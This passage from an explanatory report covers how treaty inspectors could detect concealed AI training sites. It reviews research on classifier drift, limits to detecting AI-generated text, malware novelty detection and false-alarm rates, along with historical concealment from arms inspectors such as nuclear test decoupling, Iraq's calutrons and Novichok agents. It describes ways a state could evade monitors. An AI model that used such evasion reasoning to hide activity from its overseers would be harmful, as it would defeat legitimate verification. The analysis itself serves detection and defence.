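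This suggests that a treaty could fix the set of measurements inspectors take and still let them retrain the classifier, though they would need labelled examples of recent violations. The analogy is also limited because Chen and colleagues extracted their features from complete apps, whereas a satellite image shows only the outside of a building.

### A bound on the error after a change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a classifier can do when the data change. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else. The two may agree on what counts as spam but receive very different messages. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is:

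error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ d + λ

The error is the share of all cases that the classifier mislabels. The other two terms depend on which classifiers the engineers could have built, such as all linear layers on a given set of features.

The distance d measures how differently these classifiers behave on the old and new data. Any two of them disagree at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. If no pair disagrees much more often on one set than on the other, the change in the data matters little to this kind of classifier.

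The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, the one with the lowest total error on the old and new data. λ is large if the same observation means different things before and after the change. Suppose steady power use was once a reliable sign of AI training, but ordinary data centres now show it too. Then no classifier that relies on power use alone can be accurate in both periods.

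For example, suppose a detector mislabels 2% of old cases and half of d is 10%. The best joint classifier mislabels 1% of old cases and 3% of new ones, so λ is 4%. The bound is 2% + 10% + 4% = 16%, and the reasoning behind it has three steps:

1. On old data, the detector and the joint classifier can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 2% + 1% = 3% of cases.
2. On new data they can disagree on at most 10 percentage points more, or 13%.
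3. The detector is wrong about a new case only if it disagrees with the joint classifier or the joint classifier is wrong too, so its error is at most 13% + 3% = 16%.

Before anyone has seen a new technique, engineers can measure only the error on old data. To estimate d, they need samples of the new data, but not labels. Roughly speaking, they train another classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and the better it does, the larger d is. To calculate λ, they also need labels for the new cases.

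Inspectors could collect plenty of recent, unlabelled observations to estimate d, but this would not reassure them much. If one site in 1,000 hides a violation, a new concealment method changes 0.1% of the sample and barely affects the estimate. The error, like accuracy, is also a poor measure of how well a detector catches rare violations, so a detector could miss them all and still meet a bound of 16%, or even 1%.

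The bound can also be too pessimistic. It describes the worst case, so a large value does not mean that a detector will fail.

### When violations look almost normal

Some violations may differ so little from normal cases that even the best possible detector would miss many of them. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit for this situation from the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of case. TV is the largest difference any alarm rule can achieve between the share of violations it flags and the share of normal cases it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of case look exactly alike and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

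By this definition, no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The best curve that this allows starts at a true positive rate of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 when the TV is 0.2, and at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 when the TV is 0.5.

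The limits are tighter at the low false positive rates that inspectors need. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 21% of violations if TV were 0.2, and 51% if it were 0.5. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the result holds for any two kinds of case. They argue that detection will become harder as language models improve, because the models' output will become more like human writing. As evidence, they estimated the total variation (TV) distance between web text and the output of four versions of GPT-2, and found that it was smaller for larger versions. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. This discards most of the information in the text, so the real distances could be much larger than the estimates.

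### Combining weak observations

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector often has more than one observation. Someone who suspects that a social media account is automated can examine hundreds of its posts. If the observations are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow, provided that the TV for a single observation is above zero.

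Suppose a sensor gives a suspicious reading on 60% of days at a secret data centre and on 40% of days at an ordinary one. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of site is 0.2 for a single day's reading. If inspectors take 25 independent readings and flag a site when most are suspicious, they catch about 85% of secret centres and wrongly flag about 15% of ordinary ones. With 101 readings, they catch about 98% and wrongly flag about 2%.

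The number of observations needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, averaging two of them would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the test probably contributed to the gain.

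Independent observations are hard to get in treaty inspection. If a state disguises a site's power use, it probably does so every day, so inspectors may learn little more from a hundred readings than from one. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to related observations and found that the more closely related the observations are, the more of them are needed.

Their result also concerns the best possible detector, which uses the probability of each observation in violations and in normal cases. Nobody knows the probabilities for violations that use an unseen technique. Years of stored readings might contain a weak sign of the technique, but inspectors wouldn't know which sign to add up.

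### Why no virus detector is perfect

Perfect detection is impossible even with complete access to a program. Fred Cohen proved this by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), where he defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by copying itself into them. Suppose a detector could always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus" and infects nothing if the verdict is "virus". The detector would be wrong either way, so no such detector can exist. In the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen concluded that watching a program while it runs does not avoid the problem.

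The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector could still be right nearly all the time, as the computer scientist David Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. It could even catch every virus if its users accepted some false alarms. Cohen noted that a detector exists for any particular virus, and suggested that users might tolerate both false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses. The theorem gives no error rate, so it cannot explain why one product misses 1% of new malware and another misses 40%.

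Cohen's proof is even less relevant to finding data centres. It relies on a program that can freely reverse its behaviour once it has the detector's verdict. A state with a copy of the inspectors' detector could also check whether a planned site would trigger an alarm, but the site's chips would still need electricity. Whether the state could hide the site depends on physics, money and what the inspectors measure.

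### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Once engineers have some labelled examples of a missed technique, they can look for the cause in stages. First they train a different kind of detector on only the old data, as Ojha and colleagues did with frozen CLIP. If it catches the new cases, the old data contained enough information to detect them, and the original detector had learned too narrow a set of signs. If it doesn't, they retrain on some of the new examples, using the same measurements, and test on the rest. If this works, the data had changed in a way that the measurements still capture.

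If retraining fails too, the measurements may contain too little signal. But one failed detector does not prove that, since DeFake succeeded where FOX failed. Engineers should try several quite different detectors before giving up on a source of data.

A rise in false alarms suggests that normal cases have changed, for instance because companies have started to build their data centres differently.

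The causes can also occur together, but each has its own main remedy:

- **The detector learned only known marks.** It needs more varied examples. If the violations in the training data share no single obvious mark, training has to find something more general, such as the traces that many image generators share. Variety matters more than quantity here, since a thousand more data centres with cooling towers would only reinforce the shortcut. Starting from a broadly trained foundation model can also help.
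- **The data changed.** Engineers should retrain the detector on recent cases. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they can often keep the same measurements, provided that they have reliable labels.
- **Little signal is left.** Inspectors need another kind of evidence. More readings from the same sensor help only if they are reasonably independent, and a state that has disguised a building's appearance and power use has probably affected all of them. Chip sales records or interviews with staff could still reveal the site, because the state would have to falsify those separately.

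## Flagging cases that match no known pattern

Engineers can apply the remedies in the previous section only after somebody notices that the detector has missed a violation. They might learn of a new evasion technique sooner if the detector had a third verdict, besides "violation" and "normal", for cases unlike anything in its training data, and an analyst examined those cases by hand.

A classifier's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding that a case matches no known pattern. A classifier that sorts malware into families A and B usually divides a total probability of 1 between them, so a file from a third family may get 0.95 for A only because it resembles B even less. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *CADE* that it is better to check how well the file fits A compared with the known members of A.

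### Conformal rejection

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, describe a way to make this comparison that works with almost any classifier. Their system, Transcendent, improves on an earlier one called Transcend. It has four steps:

1. Engineers hold back some labelled cases from training, to serve as calibration cases.
2. They choose a nonconformity measure, a number that rises as a case looks less typical of a class. It could be the distance from the average member of the class.
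3. When a new case arrives, the classifier predicts its class as usual. The system then computes a p-value, which is the share of that class's calibration cases that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If the p-value is below the cut-off for that class, the system withholds the verdict and sets the case aside.

Suppose a detector labels a building as a warehouse, and 6 of 200 calibration warehouses are at least as unusual as this building. The p-value is 6 ÷ 200 = 3%. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the building goes to an analyst.

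If later warehouses come from the same mix as the calibration ones, a 5% cut-off sets aside about 5% of them. The method does not guarantee that unseen techniques will get low p-values. It also needs many calibration cases. With only 20 known data centres, each one is 5% of the total, so inspectors could not reliably keep the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin, the Android classifier that declined sharply after 2014, on apps from that year and tested it on apps from the next four. They chose cut-offs that set aside less than 15% of the calibration apps. The average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.76 in the simplest version, which uses one calibration set, and from 0.48 to 0.95 in a version that divides the training data into ten parts and takes a majority vote. The system set aside an average of 26 apps a day, about 19% of the total, and the share grew as the classifier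 aged.

Pendlebury and colleagues later got much smaller gains from the simplest version on almost the same apps. Drebin's average F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.54, with 15% of apps set aside, and DeepDrebin's rose from 0.49 to 0.61, with 17% set aside. The two teams overlap, and neither paper explains the difference. Chance may have contributed, since Barbero and colleagues warn that results with a single calibration set depend heavily on which cases are in it. Labelling 1% of the new apps each month and retraining on them helped Drebin more, raising its F1 to 0.63.

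Even the large gains can be misleading, because these F1 scores cover only the apps on which the detector gave a verdict. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and sets aside 50 of the 60 it would have missed. Its true positive rate on the remaining 50 is 80%, but it has caught only 40 of the 100. The 50 it set aside will be found only if somebody examines them.

That work would include many harmless apps. In two versions of the system, the set-aside apps had an F1 of zero. F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier labels correctly, so this score doesn't show that the classifier would have mislabelled all of them, as Barbero and colleagues conclude. Drebin made about 16,500 errors in Pendlebury and colleagues' four-year test, but at 26 apps a day, the system would have set aside more than 38,000. Most of those must therefore have been harmless apps that Drebin would have labelled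 correctly.

The choice of nonconformity measure also limits which new cases the system can flag. For Drebin, Barbero and colleagues used an app's distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless apps, and counted the closest apps as the most unusual. A new kind of malware that falls far on the harmless side of the boundary therefore looks typical, so rejection catches uncertain classifications but misses confident errors. CNNSpot made this kind of error when it grouped diffusion images with real photographs.

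### Distance in a learned space

CADE measures unusualness with a separate model. It uses an autoencoder to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers. Training compares pairs of files by the distance d between their compressed versions, and adds a penalty:

- for two files of the same class: d²
- for two files of different classes: (m − d)² if d is less than a set margin m, and otherwise 0

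Files of one class therefore end up close together, and different classes end up at least roughly m apart. Yang and colleagues find the centre of each class and score a new file against it:

unusualness = |distance to centre − median distance| ÷ typical deviation

The median and the typical deviation come from the training files of that class, so a tightly packed class gets a stricter limit than a loose one. CADE flags a file if it scores above 3.5 for every class. For example, if members of a family usually lie 2.0 from its centre, with a typical deviation of 0.4, a file at 3.0 scores 2.5 and passes. A file at 4.4 scores 6, so CADE flags it if it also scores above 3.5 for every other class.

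CADE reached an average F1 of at least 0.96 at recognising unfamiliar classes of Android malware and network attacks. Yang and colleagues also trained it on 10 families of a security company's Windows malware, and it scored 0.95 when tested on 160 new families. This is strong evidence that software can flag malware families it has never seen. However, these tests mainly measure how well CADE can tell whether a sample belongs to a known class. A new harmless program might look just as unfamiliar, and a high F1 is also easier to achieve when many of the test cases are new.

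CADE's model is separate from the classifier, so it could flag a file that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. But the separation also means, as *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) points out, that CADE's distances can neglect the patterns the classifier depends on, so CADE may miss changes that cause errors. Barbero and colleagues regard CADE and Transcendent as complementary, since engineers could use a learned distance as Transcendent's nonconformity measure.

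### Learning only what is normal

A more radical approach leaves violations out of the training data. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common designs. One trains an autoencoder on normal activity and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new activity poorly. The other trains a model to predict the next event in a sequence, such as a computer's log, and raises an alarm when the model gave the actual event a very low probability.

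Such a model seems well suited to a treaty that starts with no known violations. An opponent who can study normal activity and imitate it could still evade the model, so Han and colleagues go too far in calling it immune to changes in attackers' behaviour. Their reason is that the model isn't trained on examples of attacks. The model also treats everything in its training data as normal, including any violation already under way when inspectors collected the data.

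Changes in normal activity are a bigger problem for this design than for an ordinary classifier. New devices, software patches and network protocols can make legitimate activity look strange, and the model then produces many false alarms and can miss real attacks. Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, tests whether the model's scores have shifted between an older and a newer period. It then selects the few new cases that best explain the shift for a person to label. The person is necessary because a model trained only on the older normal activity can't always distinguish a harmless change from an attack.

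### Alarms about the detector itself

OWAD tests a whole period, whereas conformal rejection and CADE judge one case at a time. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a system that combines both kinds of warning for investigators who have more suspicious files than they can examine. It ranks each week's files by their probability of being malicious and uses conformal rejection to flag individual files. Separate statistical tests compare the whole week with an earlier reference period, and an alarm means that engineers should reassess the detector. The paper, published in November, gives a detailed test plan but no results yet.

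In this design, a flag can send a file to manual review but does not change the file's place in the queue. Treaty inspectors might want a different rule, because a successful new concealment method might make a site score as probably normal but unfamiliar, and such a site should not wait at the bottom of the list.

Alarms about a whole period have a mixed record so far. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* tests one kind on EMBER2024. The researchers trained a small decision tree on each two-month period, extracted its rules, and measured how much each feature's importance had changed since the previous period. They checked whether large changes preceded a change in accuracy. For classifiers that distinguish one malware family from another, the average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the share of files that Transcendent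 set aside.

The signal was unreliable for classifiers that distinguish malware from harmless files, a task closer to an inspector's. One measure had a correlation of 0.80 for one family and −0.85 for another. With so few two-month periods, chance could produce large values in either direction. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising share of set-aside cases as a sign that a detector is getting worse, but a correlation of 0.23 makes it a weak sign.

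Alarms can also save work by telling engineers when to retrain. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested this on five families of Android malware in batches of 50 files. Their best method learns a boundary around one batch and raises an alarm if the proportion of files outside it changes markedly in a later batch. A neural network that was never retrained was 82.5% accurate. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7%, while retraining only after an alarm raised it to 94.9% with about 65% less retraining.

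Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound. Each batch also contained files from a single family that analysts had already identified, so the method detected changes in known malware. An inspectorate has no such collection of known violations to watch, and a single hidden site would barely change statistics computed across all sites.

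### A hundred and twenty false alarms

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites every month with a detector that has a false positive rate of 1%. There is one violation a year, and the detector has an 80% chance of catching it. The inspectors make 12,000 checks a year and get about 120 false alarms, along with an average of 0.8 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

0.8 ÷ (120 + 0.8) ≈ 0.7%

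The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 15,000 checks, for half of the alarms to be real. A system that set aside 15% of cases, the limit Barbero and colleagues used for calibration, would leave inspectors about 1,800 cases a year to review. Malware analysts can handle that rate more easily because many of their cases are malicious.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about attacks on computer networks. They argued that machine learning is better at finding cases similar to known examples than at recognising something new. Normal network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time. The operator also learns from an alarm only that something is unusual, not whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson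 advised researchers to look for specific, well-understood threats, but did not reject machine learning outright.

CADE recognised many unfamiliar families, which weakens the first of these arguments. The others apply more strongly to treaty inspection, where a false alarm could mean accusing a government. But inspectors have far fewer cases than a network operator and could get to know each site. If the 120 false alarms came from the same ten odd buildings every month, inspectors would need to find only ten explanations, not 120. However, a building with a known, accepted oddity would then be a good place to hide something.

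In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in general, no training method that sees only familiar cases is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector whatever unfamiliar cases appear later. The difficulty is easiest to see when the two kinds of case overlap. If some hidden centres use power just as ordinary sites do, the best detector wrongly flags some ordinary sites in order to catch them, but the familiar data don't show which ones to flag. Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is possible under extra conditions, for example when the two kinds never overlap, the number of possible cases is finite and the classifier is flexible enough.

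One can reasonably reply that the theorem concerns detectors that must work on every conceivable kind of unfamiliar case. Inspectors need to recognise only sites that could train a large model, and these must draw power and give off heat. The theorem is still a reason to prefer measurements whose values are least likely to overlap between hidden and ordinary sites.

### What is normal for an AI data centre?

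The changes that cause problems for Han and colleagues' models are routine in AI data centres. Operators install new generations of chips, update the software that divides work among them, and switch machines between training models and running finished ones. Any of these changes can alter a site's power use and network traffic within months. A model of normal behaviour built in the year a treaty was signed might soon raise alarms at most sites, and inspectors would learn to ignore it.

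Comparing sites would help inspectors find the cause of a change in power patterns. If patterns change at 200 sites after a new chip comes out, the chip is the likely cause, but a change at only one site needs its own explanation. Operators could also declare upgrades in advance so inspectors know when to expect a change. However, a state could time a forbidden training run to coincide with a declared upgrade, so inspectors would still need to check that the new pattern matches the new equipment before adding the new data to the model.

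Because an alarm can have so many harmless explanations, the first response to it should take little effort. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a website looking for fake accounts. If the detector flags an account as fake but the system sets that verdict aside, the owner only has to solve a simple puzzle at the next login. If the system accepts the verdict, the owner must prove their identity.

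Inspectors could similarly start by taking a second look at existing images, then question the operator, and visit only if doubts remain. Suppose the second look clears 90% of false alarms and the questions clear three quarters of the rest, but each step also wrongly clears 10% of the real violations that reach it. The 120 false alarms fall to three, and inspectors make between three and four visits a year, finding a violation on more than one in six. But the chance of catching the year's violation falls from 80% to about 65%. It could fall further, because a state that has made its building look ordinary from above has probably prepared its answers too.

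## Concealment methods that surprised earlier arms inspectors

Governments have hidden weapons work from arms inspectors, and scientists have found ways they could do so. The cases are too few to give error rates like those for malware detectors, but they show what each inspection system could detect, how people discovered what it missed, and how long the fix took. Three of the cases concern nuclear tests, uranium enrichment in Iraq, and the Novichok nerve agents.

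### The Geneva network of 1958

In July and August 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that instruments could easily detect tests in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder to detect, and Brown and Bethe warned in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that a fully contained explosion might be the most effective way to hide a test, because it releases no radioactivity into the air and gives no electromagnetic signal. The remaining signal is seismic waves, vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

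The conference recommended ten ships and 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the British scientist who proposed this network expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10%, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 events a year. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of September 1957.

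The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. He was right that the 90% figure applied to tests by a state that did not try to weaken the signal.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

When a bomb explodes in tight contact with rock, it melts and crushes the rock around it and pushes the rest outwards for good. That shove sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside. If the gas presses on the walls gently enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling, and they measure it by the decoupling factor:

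decoupling factor = size of the waves from an ordinary explosion ÷ size of the waves from the same explosion in a cavity

The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion's energy, so its radius grows with the cube root of that energy. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives a radius of about 25 metres for 1 kiloton in salt at a depth of a kilometre. Ten kilotons would need a radius of about 25 × 10^(1/3) = 54 metres, making the cavity more than 100 metres across. Once the cavity is large enough for the rock to spring back fully, enlarging it brings no further benefit.

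Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, presented this theory in early 1959 and calculated a decoupling factor of up to 300. The US government asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to review it. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, the panel accepted a factor of ten or more. One American test in 1958 had already produced a tenth of the signal of another test of about the same size, although nobody had tried to weaken it. The panel's own theory gave a factor of about 700, but the panel listed several gaps in it and called for experiments.

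### Measured reductions

By mid-March 1960, American scientists had finished Project Cowboy, a set of experiments with conventional explosives in salt. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes eight charges fired in two round cavities and nine fired in tight contact with the salt for comparison. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reported that the cavities weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 120 compared with tightly packed charges in salt. Latter still estimated a factor of 300 for a cavity in salt compared with an ordinary explosion in the softer rock of the Nevada test site, because even the tightly packed charges in salt had produced weaker signals than he expected in Nevada rock.

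Latter also found that decoupling declined only gradually when a charge was too large for its cavity. He concluded that a 20-kiloton explosion in a cavity suited to 1 or 2 kilotons would escape detection by the Geneva network. But the largest Cowboy charge weighed 2,000 pounds and released less than a ten-thousandth of the energy of a 20-kiloton explosion.

The first good nuclear measurement of decoupling, the weakening of an explosion's seismic signal by a cavity, came from two explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates them to 22 October 1964 and 3 December 1966. The first, Salmon, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and left a cavity. The second, Sterling, released 0.38 kilotons inside it. Computer calculations made just before Sterling had predicted a decoupling factor of about 125, but the measured factor was about 72.

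A Soviet nuclear test in 1976 was less well concealed. The Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity left by an earlier explosion. By the National Research Council's rule of thumb, the cavity was large enough to muffle only 3 to 5 kilotons fully. Later calculations, adjusted to fit the Sterling test, gave a seismic signal reduced by a factor of 50 to 65, but distant stations measured a factor of 12 to 15. The gradual decline in muffling that Latter described did not hold at this scale. Instruments as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly recognised it as a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test.

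### The missing underground ban

Bethe, who supported a test ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. He later recalled that they "seemed stunned". Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it. After several meetings, their scientists accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The participants could not agree on any countermeasure.

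In February 1960 the United States proposed that the test ban exempt underground tests up to a seismic magnitude that its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 exempted all underground tests. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Decoupling was only one obstacle to a treaty, which might have failed even without Latter's theory. American scientists had also used new test data to argue that the network would confuse many more earthquakes with explosions than the 1958 experts thought. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be confused with 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. The two governments also disagreed about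 how many inspections to allow.

The early cost estimates were also wrong. Berkner's panel thought that a large cavity would cost about a million dollars per kiloton and take six months to a year to dig. At that rate, room for a 100-ton explosion would cost about $100,000. When the United States planned a cavity of that size in 1962, it estimated that the work would cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig, even though it didn't need to hide the project.

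### How much can a state hide today?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans underground tests, and its monitoring network has more than 300 stations. A 2002 National Academies report concluded that once this network was complete, nobody could confidently hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012 the National Research Council put that limit at a few kilotons worldwide and a few hundred tons where monitoring is good.

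Detection has improved partly because a cavity muffles fast vibrations less than slow ones, and modern stations closer to the test can record the fast ones. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated decoupling factor, which measures how much the cavity weakens the signal, falls from about 70 for slow vibrations to about 15 at ten vibrations a second. The evader must also dispose of the excavated rock or brine, prevent radioactive gas from leaking and keep everyone involved quiet.

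Published detection limits can overstate how large a nuclear test a state could hide. They usually give the size of test that a network would detect 90% of the time, whereas a cautious state would want a 90% chance of escaping detection. The National Research Council calculates that such a state would have to keep its test to about a third of that size. Weapon designers have usually needed several tests, and three tests that each have a 90% chance of escaping detection have only a 73% chance (0.9³) of all escaping.

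In February 2026 the United States accused China of having used decoupling to hide a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that American officials cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan and said it did not fit an earthquake or mining. The treaty organisation's network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to determine their cause.

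The National Research Council's formula for regions where seismic waves travel well is:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion. In hard rock, where the Council considers decoupling factors of 10 to 40, the same signal could come from a hidden test of 200 to 800 tons. It could also come from 20 tons of conventional explosive, so the magnitude alone cannot show whether a hidden test took place.

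China denies the accusation. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), its ambassador in Vienna pointed out that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The network would also detect nothing if a test had been successfully muffled. In May, *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026) described the public evidence as inconclusive. Inspectors cannot visit because the treaty has not entered into force.

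More than 67 years after Latter's calculation, scientists have resumed experiments to measure how well decoupling works. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the blast was meant to imitate a decoupled nuclear explosion.

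### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. From 1972 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards there, checking that declared nuclear material was still where Iraq said it was. Inspectors counted and measured reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found none missing.

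They were right about the fuel. But since the early 1980s, Iraq had been developing ways to enrich uranium at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice inspectors went to the places Iraq had declared.

Iraq's largest uranium enrichment effort used electromagnetic separation. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so separate containers can collect them. The United States used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it for production because it used so much electricity and labour. Most experts came to regard it as obsolete. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist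 André Gsponer says he worked out Iraq's choice of method in 1979, but he wrote his report on it only after the discovery.

Inspectors discovered Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers than safeguards did. A defector described the programme, and analysts found suspicious activity in overhead images. In late June Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of an army barracks. A few days later, at another site, soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work, though it still denied that it wanted a bomb. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the electromagnetic programme the biggest shock of the post-war inspections. A United Nations inspection report later recorded that work to destroy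 the large magnets had begun.

The IAEA changed both its measurements and its inspectors' access. For environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the uranium particles on the cloths. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with a much larger share is a sign of enrichment. This works whether the uranium came from a calutron, a centrifuge or an unexpected method, because sampling detects the enriched uranium itself. Samples from North Korea in 1992 had already shown that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1995, the agency's board approved routine sampling at places that inspectors could already visit.

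The agency needed new legal powers to inspect other places, and its board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the protocol now also affects how quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion of material.

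The protocol has been a limited remedy because each state chooses whether to accept it. Syria had not accepted it when Israel bombed a building there in 2007. Four years later the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Iran applied the protocol for several years and then stopped in February 2021.

### Novichok agents and the general-purpose ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lists chemicals in schedules. States must declare certain work with these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The ban is much broader than the schedules and covers every toxic chemical unless the purpose is permitted, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose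 criterion.

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists began to develop in the 1970s. Two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fyodorov, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the same month that negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mirzayanov had worked in the programme, and the authorities arrested him the next month. The convention's lists of chemicals did not include the new agents. Using them as weapons was still illegal, but nobody had to declare a factory just because it made them.

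The warning had little effect on inspections for a quarter of a century. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a book in 2008, but in 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still thought they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet, since adding the agents to a public list would tell others what to make. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, which included no Novichoks.

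On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed their result the following month. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. On 27 November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichoks to its most strictly controlled list, adopting two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. These were the first additions to the list since the convention took effect, and they became binding on 7 June 2020.

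Ten weeks later the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones. It was not on the list, but the general-purpose ban still covered it.

### Who found each gap, and when

| Concealment | Years hidden before it became known | Became known | Main remedy | Time to the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
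| Tests in cavities | None known | Early 1959 | Monitoring that limits hidden tests to 1–2 kilotons, by the 2002 assessment | About 43 years |
| Iraq's enrichment | About 9 | Mid-1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years |
| Novichok agents | About 20 | September 1992 | Listing, November 2019 | About 27 years |

The dates for cavities are the least exact, because monitoring improved gradually and the treaty is still not in force.

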